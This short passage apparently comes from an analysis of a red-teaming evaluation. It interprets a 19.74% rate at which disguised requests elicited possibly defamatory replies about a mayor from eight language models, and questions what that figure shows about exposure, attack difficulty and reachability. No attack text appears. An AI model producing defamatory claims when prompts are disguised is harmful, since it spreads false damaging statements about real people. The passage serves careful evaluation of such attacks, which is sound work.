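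If the judge were reliable, the 19.74% would be the average elicitation probability for one set of disguised requests across eight models. It would not measure exposure, because people who ask these models about a mayor rarely disguise their questions. It also doesn't show how hard it is to find a working attack, because the testers chose attacks that other people had already found. The result could support reachability for a particular model if a person read that model's flagged replies and confirmed that at least one was defamatory.
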